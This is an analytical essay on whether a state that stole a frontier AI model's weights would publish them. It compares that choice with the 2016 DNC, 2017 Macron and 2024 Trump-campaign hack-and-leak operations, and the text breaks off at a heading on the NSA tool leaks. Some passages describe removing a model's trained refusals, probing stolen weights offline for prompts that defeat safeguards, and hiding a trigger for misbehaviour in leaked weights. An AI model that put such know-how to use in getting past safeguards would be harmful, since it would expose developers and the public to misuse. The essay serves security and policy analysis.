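# Would a State Publish Stolen AI Model Weights to Erase a Rival's Lead?

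## Model weights and the choices of a state that steals them

Model weights are the numbers that are adjusted during training and make up the finished AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, are an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. A state that stole them could keep them for its own use or publish them online.

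No government is publicly known to have published a stolen AI model. Any estimate of when one would do so has to rest on incentives and on related cases: the publication of politicians' emails by spies, the release of an intelligence agency's hacking tools, leaks of AI weights, and the free release of near-frontier models by Chinese companies.

### What the files contain

To run a language model, software splits text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer's computers run this calculation on an enormous body of text, measure the error in each prediction, and adjust every weight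 slightly to reduce it. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, writes working code and refuses harmful requests.

Zougkalas (2026) points out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that building the most advanced AI systems takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. Nearly all of the result ends up in the weights, so a thief who takes them gets much of the value without the spending. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up only one terabyte. That fits on a wallet-sized drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours.

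A state that steals a model's weights does not get the training data, the training code, or the people who know which experiments failed. It therefore has the owner's capability as of the day of the theft, but no ready way to make the next model. It also doesn't get the owner's filters and monitoring, which are separate software on the owner's servers. Refusals trained into the weights do come with them, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

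Holding a model's weights differs from having access to the model, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* illustrates. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model on the company's machines. They used it to run Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it after a tip in April 2026.

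It could do that because the model had never left its servers. Nobody can do the same for a copy on a stranger's disk. After publication, anyone who has downloaded the weights can pass on more copies, and a court order works only on hosts that choose or have to obey it. A company can change a stolen password, and a software maker can patch a flaw that a leaked hacking tool exploits, but leaked weights keep working. The owner can only build something better and wait for the stolen model to become obsolete.

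### How well developers guard their weights

The usual yardstick comes from RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to US national security work. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
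4. most standard operations by the leading state hacking services
5. most top-priority operations by the very best of those services

Level 4 is therefore the lowest level at which a company's defences are meant to stop a capable government, and only level 5 is meant to stop one that has made the theft a priority.

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it. According to Zougkalas, the newspaper's sources were two people who knew the results. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays the newspaper's interviews. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what defence against China would take. Anne Neuberger,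 a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require them to do more.

Anthropic disputes the characterisation because RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders can miss controls that a company does not advertise, so the exact number should be treated with caution, but the objection does little to weaken the broader finding. According to Mehta, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter analysis, likewise puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3.

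Mehta reports that Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of the supply chain and restricting which employees can reach sensitive information. Each of these security measures could slow the development of new models. A company that is ahead thus has to give up some of its lead to protect the rest, and a company that fears its competitors more than spies will be tempted to delay the measures. Meanwhile, there is more to gain from theft. Mehta notes that the alarm followed a disclosure by US officials that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards, including some that protect national security information.

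Although defences are weak, there was no known case of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by experts from many countries. Weights have got out in other ways, as when someone put Meta's LLaMA model online in 2023. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system that year and took information about its technology.

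The incidents that came to light in 2026 are further evidence that AI developers are exposed, but none is a confirmed theft of weights. The Anthropic contractors had access to a model but never to its weights. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were working within a bug-hunting program, in which outsiders look for flaws for the company to fix, Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. Still, if three people and a commercial AI model can get in, a state service with hundreds of staff should have some chance of doing the same. It might still not reach the weights, which developers guard more closely than most of their systems.

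The lack of any known case is fairly weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights, because a state that stole them to use would have every reason to keep quiet, and the owner might never find out. It is much better evidence that no state has published them, since nobody could put a frontier model online without the world noticing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether no state has obtained such weights or one has and has so far preferred to keep them.

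### What a thief can do with them

The state's simplest choice is to run the model in secret, if it has the hardware. Its programmers, analysts and hackers can then use the model as it was when stolen. The owner loses its advantage over the thief for as long as that model stays current, but keeps its advantage over everyone else, along with its customers and prices. If the theft goes unnoticed, the state may be able to steal the next model the same way.

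The state's engineers can also search the stolen model for prompts that defeat its safeguards. They can do this for as long as they like, without sending requests that the owner could see and block, and then use the prompts against the owner's live product. For the owner, this may be worse than quiet use of the model, because a hostile state now knows weaknesses in the product that the owner does not. The state's developers can also distil the model, which means training another model on its outputs, with no limit on the number of outputs.

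A third possibility is to sell the weights or pass them to an ally. The thief gains money or favours but loses some exclusivity, the part of a capability's value that depends on others not having it. It also loses control, because a buyer can resell or publish the files, and each new holder is another possible source of leaks about the theft. The owner then faces several unexpected competitors instead of one.

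A state could use the weights for blackmail, threatening to publish them unless the owner paid or the owner's government dropped a sanction. To make the threat credible, it would have to prove that it had the weights, which would alert the owner and probably prompt it to cut off the state's access. A political demand would also make attribution (establishing who carried out the intrusion) much easier. The owner could never check that the state had deleted its copies, so it ought not to pay much for a promise to do so.

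Publishing the weights adds nothing to what the thief can do, because the thief already has the model. It also ends the thief's exclusivity and very likely its access to the owner's systems. The owner, which had lost its advantage only over the thief, now loses it over everyone with the hardware to run the model. Any gain to the publishing state therefore has to come from what others do with the weights or how they react to them, and some of those others will be its rivals and enemies.

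A state can use a stolen model privately for half a year and then publish it, when keeping it secret has lost most of its value, but it cannot make the model secret again after publishing it. This is a reason to wait. However, the owner will release newer models in the meantime, so publishing the old one will do less damage.

### What publishing would have to achieve

A state might publish stolen weights to erase a rival's lead, which is the time a follower would need to match the leader's current capability. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead of the field, and the thief publishes the leader's best model two months after its completion. Everyone who can run the model is then two months behind in what they can use. Their ability to build the next model improves much less, because they still lack the data, code and experience, and the leader may pull away again at its old pace. The release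 would succeed only if the gap stayed smaller for a long time, or if the owner lost so many customers, or had to cut its prices so far, that it could no longer pay for the same rate of progress. The second route is called commoditization, in which a product that earned its maker a premium becomes one that anyone can supply cheaply.

Either route depends on wide adoption, which is harder to achieve with a stolen model. Companies with legal departments will hesitate to build products on stolen property. They also can't be sure whether the anonymous publisher altered the weights first, for example by training the model to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. The people least worried about these risks are mostly not the customers whose departure would hurt the owner. A state that is second in the race has a further reason not to publish, because whoever is third would get the same weights.

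The other aim is to cause disorder. The model need not be the newest, but it must be either capable of serious harm once someone has removed its safeguards or famous enough that its release causes a panic. The publishing state succeeds if the owner's country suffers more than its own. Criminals might use the model against the owner country's companies, the government there might clamp down on its own developers, and allies might stop trusting it with their secrets. But the files work equally well against hospitals and banks in the publisher's own country, so the state has to believe that it is less exposed or better prepared, or that fear alone will cause most of the disruption.

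A state could want both to erase a rival's lead and to cause disorder, but these goals call for different releases. Erasing a lead requires a recent model and a public calm enough to adopt it, while the alarm needed for disorder would lead governments to ban the files and respectable companies to avoid them. A state trying to close the gap should also publish while the model is still new, whereas one seeking disorder might wait for an election or a diplomatic crisis.

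### Publishing weights as a hack-and-leak operation

States already steal digital material in order to publish it. In *The Simulation of Scandal*, James Shires (2020) calls this a hack-and-leak operation, in which someone breaks into a target's systems, takes private material and releases it to the public. Shires chose the term partly because hacks and leaks are hard to separate in practice. Leakers may claim that hacked material came from a whistleblower, while victims may prefer to say they were hacked. The category can include model weights, since Shires observes that leaks can release capabilities in the form of computer code as well as documents.

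Shires studied four hack-and-leak operations against political figures in the United States between 2016 and 2019. Public accusations linked them to governments including those of the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. He argues that such operations try to turn the public's moral judgment against the target. But when people discover the hacking, the hack itself often becomes the scandal, and the leaker is accused instead of the target. This is one reason to publish through a front persona, an invented group or individual. In two of the four cases, the leaker posed as an activist.

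Leaked emails do damage through the people who read and believe them, but model weights contain no embarrassing correspondence. Publishing them would embarrass the owner only for failing to protect them, and the theft itself would compete with that failure for public attention. This would matter to a state that wanted disorder, because it needs the public to blame the owner or at least to be frightened. A state that wanted to erase a lead would care about public opinion mainly where it put off potential users, since a model can be useful to someone who neither knows nor cares who posted it.

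## The 2016 release of Democratic Party emails

The best-documented hack-and-leak operation took place during the 2016 US presidential election. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, stole emails from the Democratic Party and the campaign of its candidate, Hillary Clinton, then made them public. The GRU could have kept the emails for its own use, as a thief of model weights could keep the weights. The consequences Russia faced for publishing the emails are mostly on record.

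The most detailed account is *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), a District of Columbia grand jury's indictment of twelve GRU officers. Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report, which the U.S. Department of Justice released in 2019, covers the same events, as does the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's five-volume *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. None of the twelve officers has stood trial, so no court has tested the charges. But the investigators had server records, payment trails and private messages, and senators of both parties agreed on who was responsible.

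### From the break-ins to WikiLeaks

One GRU unit, Unit 26165, broke into accounts and networks, and another, Unit 74455, helped publish and promote the stolen material. In March 2016 GRU officers began sending Clinton's staff emails meant to trick them into revealing their passwords. John Podesta, the campaign's chairman, was among those tricked, and on about 21 March the officers copied more than 50,000 emails from his account. In April they entered the network of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives, and from there the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party. By early June they had taken opposition research, strategy papers and thousands of staff emails.

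The GRU began preparing to publish almost at once. It registered dcleaks.com on 19 April, the day after it entered the DNC's network and five weeks before it took the DNC emails that later caused the most trouble. DCLeaks opened on 8 June, and its operators claimed to be American activists. According to the grand jury, the site drew over a million page views before it closed in March 2017.

On 14 June the DNC announced that Russian government hackers had broken in. Within a day the GRU had created a second front persona, Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. The GRU hid its role carelessly. Shortly before the persona's first blog post, someone logged into a Moscow server managed by the GRU's Unit 74455 and searched for several odd English phrases that then appeared in the post. According to Mueller, Guccifer 2.0 published thousands of documents between 15 June and 18 October, some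 grouped by competitive state. The persona also sent files privately to people who could use them. A candidate for Congress received material about an opponent, and a blogger who covered Florida politics got about 2.5 gigabytes of party data.

On 22 June WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, asked Guccifer 2.0 for new material and promised "a much higher impact than what you are doing". Two weeks later it asked for anything about Clinton before the Democratic convention, where it expected her to win over the supporters of Bernie Sanders, her defeated rival for the nomination. After several failed attempts, the GRU sent WikiLeaks an archive of about one gigabyte in mid-July. On 22 July, three days before the convention opened, WikiLeaks published more than 20,000 emails and other documents from the DNC.

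WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails, which the GRU had held since March, on 7 October. That afternoon, the *Washington Post* had released an old recording in which Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, talked crudely about women. WikiLeaks published the first 2,050 emails about half an hour later, according to a summary of the Senate committee's fifth volume by Lawfare, a website on national security law. By 7 November, the day before the election, it had released more than 50,000 documents in 33 batches. Lawfare describes evidence that Roger Stone, an associate of Trump, wanted the emails out in time to distract from the recording. Mueller could not establish whether Stone had any part in the timing.

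### Why the GRU published the emails

The emails had some intelligence value even if kept secret. They showed what the Democrats knew about Trump, where they planned to campaign, and how the advisers of a likely president talked among themselves. The Senate committee found that US officials at first took the break-in for ordinary espionage, and that even in mid-July, a month after the first documents appeared, they generally did not think Russia was trying to influence the election. A company that discovers that its model's weights were stolen could make the same mistake, because the intrusion looks much the same whatever the thief plans to do with them.

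The GRU lost little of this private value by publishing the emails. It still knew what Podesta had written, even though others could now read it too. It also kept some access to the Democrats' systems. The DNC had noticed the intrusion in May, before the GRU published anything, and a security company removed most of the GRU's software in June. But one program remained on the DNC's network until October, and in September, while publishing material from an earlier theft, the GRU copied about 300 gigabytes from the DNC's account with a cloud provider.

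The operation also cost little. The grand jury alleged that the officers laundered a little more than $95,000, mostly in bitcoin, to pay for servers, web addresses and other infrastructure. That figure excludes salaries and the development of the hacking tools, but the GRU would have paid for most of those anyway for espionage.

Publishing the emails also let the GRU hurt Clinton, but for this it needed an audience, and its own outlets reached only a limited one. Nextgov's *Russian-Linked Group Leaks US Lawmakers’ Phone Numbers, Emails* (August 2016) noted that a DCLeaks release did not have the effect of a big WikiLeaks one. WikiLeaks had a famous name, a searchable archive and the attention of journalists. Its July release also contained more damaging material than the documents Guccifer 2.0 had posted in June, so the outlet explains only part of the difference in effect.

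The GRU also had to time the releases well. The DNC emails reached Sanders's supporters in late July, just as the party was asking them to unite behind Clinton. The same emails would have meant less in February, when few voters were paying attention, and could not have lost her any votes after 8 November. The GRU gave up nothing by holding back Podesta's emails for more than six months, and it gained a month of daily news coverage just before the election.

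### The effects on the campaign and the vote

IBTimes UK's *Guccifer 2.0 returns* reported at the time that the July emails appeared to show DNC officials favouring Clinton over Sanders. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, the party's chair, announced her resignation on the eve of the convention. WILL, an Illinois public broadcaster, attributes her resignation directly to the emails. Other senior DNC officials left within days.

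Trump's campaign had prepared for the releases and used them heavily. His deputy campaign chairman, Rick Gates, recalled that Trump's plane once waited half an hour so that he could work the DNC emails into his next speech. On 7 October the US government formally blamed Russia for the hacking, and according to Lawfare the campaign kept promoting Podesta's emails while casting doubt on the accusation. The press also spread the material. Two days after the first batch of Podesta's emails came out, a moderator at the second presidential debate asked Clinton about the extracts it contained from her paid speeches, and the question reached tens of millions of people who would never have searched a WikiLeaks archive.

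It is much harder to show that any of this changed votes. Trump won the election by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes, so a very small effect in the right places would have been enough to decide it. Effects that small are the hardest for researchers to detect. The emails were national news, so researchers have no group of voters who had not heard of them to use as a comparison. The effect of the emails is also hard to separate from that of other events. Clinton's lead in national polls grew in the first ten days after Podesta's emails began to appear, probably because of the Trump recording and the debates. It shrank in the last two weeks, when the FBI announced that it was examining new emails in a separate inquiry into her use of a private server. Many voters probably never distinguished between the two sets of emails.

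Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, made the most serious attempt to get around these problems in *Cyberwar* (2018). Moderators had drawn on the hacked speeches in the second and third debates, so she used surveys to compare people who had watched those debates with people who had not. The viewers were more likely to believe that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private, even after Jamieson adjusted for other differences between the groups. This is decent evidence that the emails hurt Clinton's reputation, but weaker evidence about their effect on votes, because people choose whether to watch a debate, and those who watched also heard everything else Trump said about her.

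A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* by Gregory Eady and colleagues has a stronger design, but it examined Russian troll accounts on Twitter. These accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online, and had little to do with the GRU's leaks. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 Americans more than once during 2016 and linked their answers to the posts in each person's Twitter feed. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the troll accounts' posts and changes in attitudes or voting. This is a reason not to assume that a foreign operation worked because it was large, but it doesn't show whether the leaked emails had an effect.

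Politicians have been more confident than the evidence allows. In January 2017 Trump said that the Russian efforts had "absolutely no effect" on the outcome. HuffPost (2017) pointed out that the US intelligence agencies had not reached that conclusion in the assessment they published that month. They had not concluded the opposite either. PBS NewsHour reported that the agencies did not suggest Russia had tampered with vote counting, but the emails could only have worked by changing minds, which nobody can check by recounting ballots.

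The uncertainty may not have mattered much to Russia. The GRU had damaged Hillary Clinton, whom most forecasters expected to win, and Americans then spent years arguing about whether a foreign government had decided the election. That argument would have served a state that wanted disorder even if the emails had changed no votes.

### What the operation cost Russia

The front personas fooled almost nobody who looked closely about Russia's role. The DNC's security company had blamed Russian state hackers before Guccifer 2.0 existed, and the US government publicly agreed less than four months later. Russia still never admitted involvement. IBTimes UK reports that President Vladimir Putin repeatedly dismissed the idea that the Kremlin was involved, although the US agencies said he had ordered the operation. Guccifer 2.0 returned in January 2017 and insisted that the leaks had "totally no relation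 to the Russian government". Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, also denied that Russia had given him the files. These denials were useful even if they didn't convince investigators, because they gave people who liked the leaks a reason to keep using them.

Before the election the US government did little beyond issuing warnings, including one from President Barack Obama to Putin at a summit in early September. The Senate committee found that officials held back because they feared that they would seem to be helping Clinton, that alarming the public would undermine confidence in the vote, and that Russia might respond with something worse. The formal accusation of 7 October made less of an impression than officials had expected. It came out about half an hour before the Trump recording, and Podesta's emails followed within another half hour.

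Obama responded on 29 December 2016 by expelling 35 Russian officials, closing two Russian compounds in the United States and imposing sanctions on the GRU, among others. The Treasury added sanctions on senior GRU officers in March 2018. The indictment that July exposed the accused officers' names and methods and made foreign travel risky for them. These measures were a nuisance for Russia's intelligence services, but a modest penalty for a government already under heavier sanctions for its 2014 invasion of Ukraine.

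There is little sign that the US warnings and penalties deterred Russia. Records that investigators later obtained show that the GRU started copying the DNC's cloud data on about 20 September, two weeks after Obama spoke to Putin, and Podesta's emails had yet to be released. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of some administration officials, who told the Senate committee that their warnings before the election had worked, and of Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, who said that she had seen no indication of further hacking before the vote. In May 2017, less than five months after the expulsions, somebody published the stolen files of Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in France, and US prosecutors later charged a GRU officer over the intrusions.

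In January 2017, US agencies predicted that such efforts would become the "new normal", according to Morning Consult's *Intel Report* (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Foreign Intelligence Services* describes years of further expulsions, indictments and sanctions by the United States and its allies. Yet *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025), from the US defence research organisation CNA, describes a Russian intelligence effort that had grown broader since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, with more emphasis on the number of operations than on their precision.

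Russia did not, however, release stolen party emails on the scale of 2016 during the US elections of 2018 or 2020. The threat of punishment may have contributed. But campaigns had also improved their security and editors had become warier of hacked material, and either change would have made a repeat less rewarding.

### Revealing and enabling

Much of the GRU's method would work for model weights. A state could invent a persona, pay for servers in cryptocurrency, find a better-known outlet and deny everything. It could also expect some people to use the weights even after a government had named it as the thief, as Trump's campaign did with the emails. Unlike emails, which harm their owner by what they reveal, weights would harm their owner by what they let other people do. In this respect they are closer to the US National Security Agency hacking tools that an anonymous group began publishing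 in August 2016, during the email operation.

A reporter who finds one embarrassing email can bring it to millions of people, who can read it without the archive or any particular skill. Stolen weights have no effect until people with the right hardware run the model. A state that published them would therefore need people to keep using the model, whereas the GRU needed a few weeks of public attention.

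A state trying to erase a rival's lead would be mistaken to wait as the GRU did with Podesta's emails, because a stolen model loses value every month. The state also could not spread the release over many batches, as happened with the emails, which came out in 33. Each batch of emails contained something a journalist could use by itself, but a fraction of a model's weights is useless without the rest. The state would therefore get one release and one burst of news from each model it stole.

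The GRU could also choose whom it hurt. It published Democratic strategy papers without having to worry that they would harm Russia, because nobody could use a memo about Florida voters to attack Moscow. The emails' value to the GRU also did not depend much on being the only one to have them. A state that published model weights would have to worry both that others would use them against it and that it would lose the benefit of exclusive access, so the low risk of publishing in 2016 is a poor guide to the risk of publishing a frontier model.

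The American response in 2016 is also an uncertain guide to how the United States would respond to the publication of a model's weights. The government was slow to defend the victim in 2016 because it was one side in an election. It would not have that difficulty with an AI company. If officials regarded the model as a national security asset, they would have fewer reasons to hold back, and a state that expected no punishment beyond 35 expulsions could be badly mistaken.

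## The 2017 release of Macron campaign files

Six months after the 2016 US election, someone published internal files from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, two days before France's deciding vote. The method resembled Russia's against the Democrats, but the files caused no scandal and Macron won easily. The most detailed account is Jeangène Vilmer's *The “Macron Leaks” Operation* (2019). He directed a research institute at the French defence ministry, so his praise for the authorities deserves some caution, though he also gives considerable credit to luck and the hackers' mistakes.

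### The theft and the release

Of the four main candidates, only Macron did not favour lifting European sanctions on Russia. In the second round, on 7 May, he faced Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front, which had borrowed €9.4 million from a bank in Moscow. Until late January, polls had pointed to a contest between Le Pen and the conservative François Fillon, either of whom would have suited the Kremlin. Macron became the front-runner only in February, so anyone who wanted to damage him had little time.

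The phishing began in December 2016. Hackers sent Macron's staff links to convincing copies of sign-in pages, and emails that seemed to come from colleagues. One email offered cybersecurity advice in the name of Mounir Mahjoubi, the campaign's digital manager. The hackers got into at least five accounts, which belonged to a speechwriter, the treasurer, two members of parliament and the president of Macron's youth movement. The newest email they took was dated 24 April, eleven days before the release.

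The release came on Friday 5 May and contained 15 gigabytes of data. The full archive held 71,848 emails, according to a WikiLeaks statement quoted by Fortune (2017). Most accounts give the figure as 21,075, which is the number WikiLeaks later verified.

The files first went up on Archive.org, an online library, probably that morning. Links to them appeared on PasteBin, a file-sharing site, at 7:59 pm and on the forum 4chan at 8:35. William Craddick, founder of the American website Disobedient Media, posted a link on Twitter at 8:47. Two minutes later Jack Posobiec, a pro-Trump activist with more than 100,000 followers, added the hashtag #MacronLeaks. WikiLeaks followed at 9:31, and Le Pen's supporters in France joined in only after that. The hashtag reached 47,000 tweets in three and a half hours and almost half a million in a day, with help from thousands of automated accounts.

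Macron's campaign responded at 11:56 pm, four minutes before France's legal campaign silence began. It said that hackers had stolen real documents and that the people circulating them had added fakes. The silence barred candidates from making public statements for 44 hours, until the last polls closed on Sunday evening.

### Real files mixed with forgeries

Most of the material was genuine. Jeangène Vilmer cites a journalist who investigated the files for a year and put the authentic share at about 80 per cent. Whoever prepared the release added messages in which Macron's staff appeared to discuss buying cocaine. They also included a folder labelled as if it held new information about Macron. The folder contained papers from 2002 about a SIM card maker and a businessman, neither connected to him, but it started a rumour that he was arming Islamic State.

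Other fakes came from the campaign itself. Mahjoubi said his team had created false accounts, filled them with fake documents and fed made-up logins to the hackers to make them waste time working out what was real. In one email, apparently a plant, a Macron official discussed replacing Airbus military aircraft with Boeing ones and copied in a CIA agent called Bill Trumendous, a character from a French spy comedy. The publishers evidently did not recognize the name, which suggests they had not read the files closely.

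The mixture of real and fake emails helped Macron. One of his colleagues later admitted that the obvious fakes had let the campaign pass off real emails as false, including one about laying off as many employees as possible after 5 May. Nobody outside the campaign could work out over a weekend which emails were real. KSL's *WikiLeaks issues leaked Macron campaign emails to its site* reports that WikiLeaks eventually did so with DKIM signatures. A mail server attaches these codes to a message, and they stop matching if someone changes the text. WikiLeaks published the verified emails on 31 July, twelve weeks after the vote.

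### Why the release failed

Macron was 20 to 25 points ahead in the polls and won with 66.1 per cent of the vote. Hardly any leak could have beaten him at that stage, so his win cannot be credited to any of the defences. A separate question is why a front-runner's private files attracted so little interest, when the Democrats' emails had been news for weeks.

The main reason is that the files were dull. French journalists went through them after the election and found nothing illegal. The same voters had shown they would punish a candidate over real revelations. Fillon had been the favourite until the newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* reported on payments to his wife, and Boris Toucas argues in CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* that its reporting affected the election far more than the hackers did. Macron was partly lucky, because he had not been in politics long enough to leave much to find. But his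 staff had also expected to be hacked. One staff member said they used email for trivial matters and encrypted apps for confidential ones, and discussed anything sensitive face to face.

Blaming the timing also has good support. The silence stopped Macron from replying, but it also stopped Le Pen from using the files and left journalists no time to search them. WikiLeaks itself said that evening that the leak was "too late to shift the election". But the dull contents may have been the reason for the delay. Hackers with nothing scandalous to show might well have hoped that voters would see a huge archive and assume the worst.

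The leak also reached France mostly through foreigners writing in English. A Belgian researcher found that 76 per cent of the 1,654 accounts most involved in spreading it were not French. The tone changed as French users woke up on Saturday. DFRLab's *#MacronLeaks Campaign Hits Resistance*, an analysis from a research group that tracks disinformation, found that seven of the ten most shared posts that morning were in French, and five of those attacked or mocked the leak. Many of the half-million tweets therefore came from people mocking it.

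The effect of the forgeries and decoys is harder to judge. They gave the campaign an excuse to dismiss the whole archive, but the genuine emails would have bored most readers anyway. The claim that decoys slowed the hackers down comes from the campaign, which had good reason to boast, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

Press restraint kept the contents out of most mainstream coverage that weekend. At 11:30 pm on Friday, the broadcasting regulator wrote to television and radio stations, asking them not to pass on election information from online platforms. The next day the electoral commission asked all media not to report what the files contained, and reminded them that spreading false information could be a crime. Most complied. *Le Monde* said it would still publish any revelations once it had investigated them. It is unclear whether editors would have waited if the files had revealed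 an obvious crime.

The evidence that official warnings helped is weaker. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a workshop for the parties in October 2016 and visited Macron's headquarters in February, which probably made his staff more careful. Ministers also publicly threatened retaliation, and President François Hollande warned Vladimir Putin privately, but the release went ahead. Jeangène Vilmer infers from the amateurish attack that the warnings made the foreign power behind it hold back, but haste would also explain why the attack was amateurish.

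### Eight years to an official accusation

Suspicion fell on Russia before the files were released. In April 2017 the security company Trend Micro linked the phishing to APT28, researchers' name for a hacking group run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Some of the leaked spreadsheets also contained the name, in Cyrillic, of the last person to edit them. Russian journalists found the same name on a conference list, which identified the person as a specialist from Unit 26165, the GRU unit that had broken into the Democrats' networks. But the name in the spreadsheets could have been planted, and the director of ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, said in June 2017 that the attack was so simple that it "could have been practically anyone".

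The United States acted first, in October 2020, when it charged six officers of another GRU unit, 74455, with a series of attacks. These included the phishing and "related hack-and-leak efforts" against Macron's party, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware*. Fry and Rebo's *Summary* (2020) of the indictment adds that a GRU-controlled account offered campaign documents to several people in France between 12 and 26 April 2017. Prosecutors did not identify who began publishing the documents in May.

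France did not assign blame until 29 April 2025, when the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) said that the GRU had used APT28 in "attempts to destabilize the French elections in 2017". It was the first time France had officially blamed the GRU for such attacks, according to Daily Sabah's *France accuses Russia’s military intelligence of repeated cyberattacks* (2025). Researchers usually associate APT28 with Unit 26165, whereas the Americans had charged officers of Unit 74455. Since the two units had worked together in 2016, both governments could be right. France has not shown its evidence on 2017, and the technical report that ANSSI released the same day as the ministry's statement covers only activity since 2021.

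An accusation made eight years late can do little to deter a state from publishing stolen material. But France was unusually reluctant to accuse attackers publicly, and a state that published an American company's model would face the US government, which names attackers much faster.

### Iran and the Trump campaign in 2024

In 2024 hackers tried the method on Donald Trump's campaign. US prosecutors alleged that a group linked to the Iranian government stole the passwords of several campaign staff in May and June. From 22 July someone calling himself Robert sent internal documents to Politico, and the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* also received material. The material included the campaign's 271-page report on the weaknesses of JD Vance, Trump's running mate.

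All three reported the apparent hack but declined to print the documents, as Bauder describes in *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won’t print leaked emails* (2024). Politico's spokesman said the origin of the documents was more newsworthy than their contents. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at ProPublica, thought the papers had "overlearned the lesson of 2016". The papers were also in an easier position than in 2016, when WikiLeaks had put the Democrats' emails online and editors could no longer keep them from the public. Robert offered the files privately, so a few editors could keep their contents from being published.

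News outlets' caution kept the stolen Trump campaign material from being published for about two months. The Business Standard's *Accused Iranian hackers successfully peddle stolen Trump emails* describes how Robert then found less cautious outlets. American Muckrakers, a political committee run by a Democratic operative, began posting campaign emails on 26 September, and the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance report on the newsletter platform Substack. By then prosecutors had charged three Iranians over the hack. The leaks had no visible effect on the campaign, and Trump won the election. As in France, the material was weak, since reporters had already found much of what Vance had said against Trump, so neither case tested whether restraint could contain a real scandal.

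Leaks of this kind have continued. In mid-2025 Robert threatened to release or sell about 100 gigabytes of further emails from Trump's circle, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran-linked hackers threaten to release Trump aides' emails*. SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency tried to discredit the material in advance by calling the threat "digital propaganda". In September 2026 an anonymous group gave files from Russia's election commission to Important Stories, an investigative outlet, which said it had authenticated them. Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers claim breach of Russian election systems days before parliamentary vote*, does not name a state behind the group.

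In July 2025, a group linked to Iran published passports and other identity documents of five employees of Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster outside Iran. It released them on the messaging service Telegram, and AI chatbots spread the information further, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots*. The leak put those five people at risk whether or not journalists covered it.

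### Which defences would work for model weights

Published weights would be similar in that respect, so press restraint would achieve little. A state could post the files without the help of newspapers, and the people most able to use them would hear about them on developer forums. Newspapers could leave out links and avoid feeding a panic, but that would hinder only a state that wanted to cause disorder.

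Doubts about whether leaked weights were real would fade quickly. Macron's staff could disown a real email for a weekend because readers had no way to check it, but anyone with the hardware can run a leaked model on hard problems and compare its answers with those of the owner's public product. A forger would already need a frontier model to fake the abilities of one.

If the publisher had hidden a trigger for bad behaviour in the model, running it would not reveal the trigger. The owner could use Macron's argument and warn that the files might contain additions outsiders could not find. It could check by comparing the files with its own copy, but it would have no commercial reason to announce a match. The warning would protect the owner's sales more than it would protect the public, since criminals would mostly ignore it.

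A developer could get some use from decoys before a theft by leaving false model files where intruders would look. A thief would discover a broken model on first running it, but a weaker model labeled as the best one might fool the thief for longer. The decoys would be more useful as an alarm, because no employee would have a reason to copy them and any attempt would reveal an intruder.

The defence that served Macron best was his staff's practice of keeping sensitive matters out of their email. An AI developer has no equivalent, because a model's abilities are contained in its weights. Toucas concluded from the French case that secrets should become "obsolete or dubious if published". It is hard to cast doubt on a working model, so the developer would have to make it obsolete with a better one.

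## The Shadow Brokers release of NSA hacking tools

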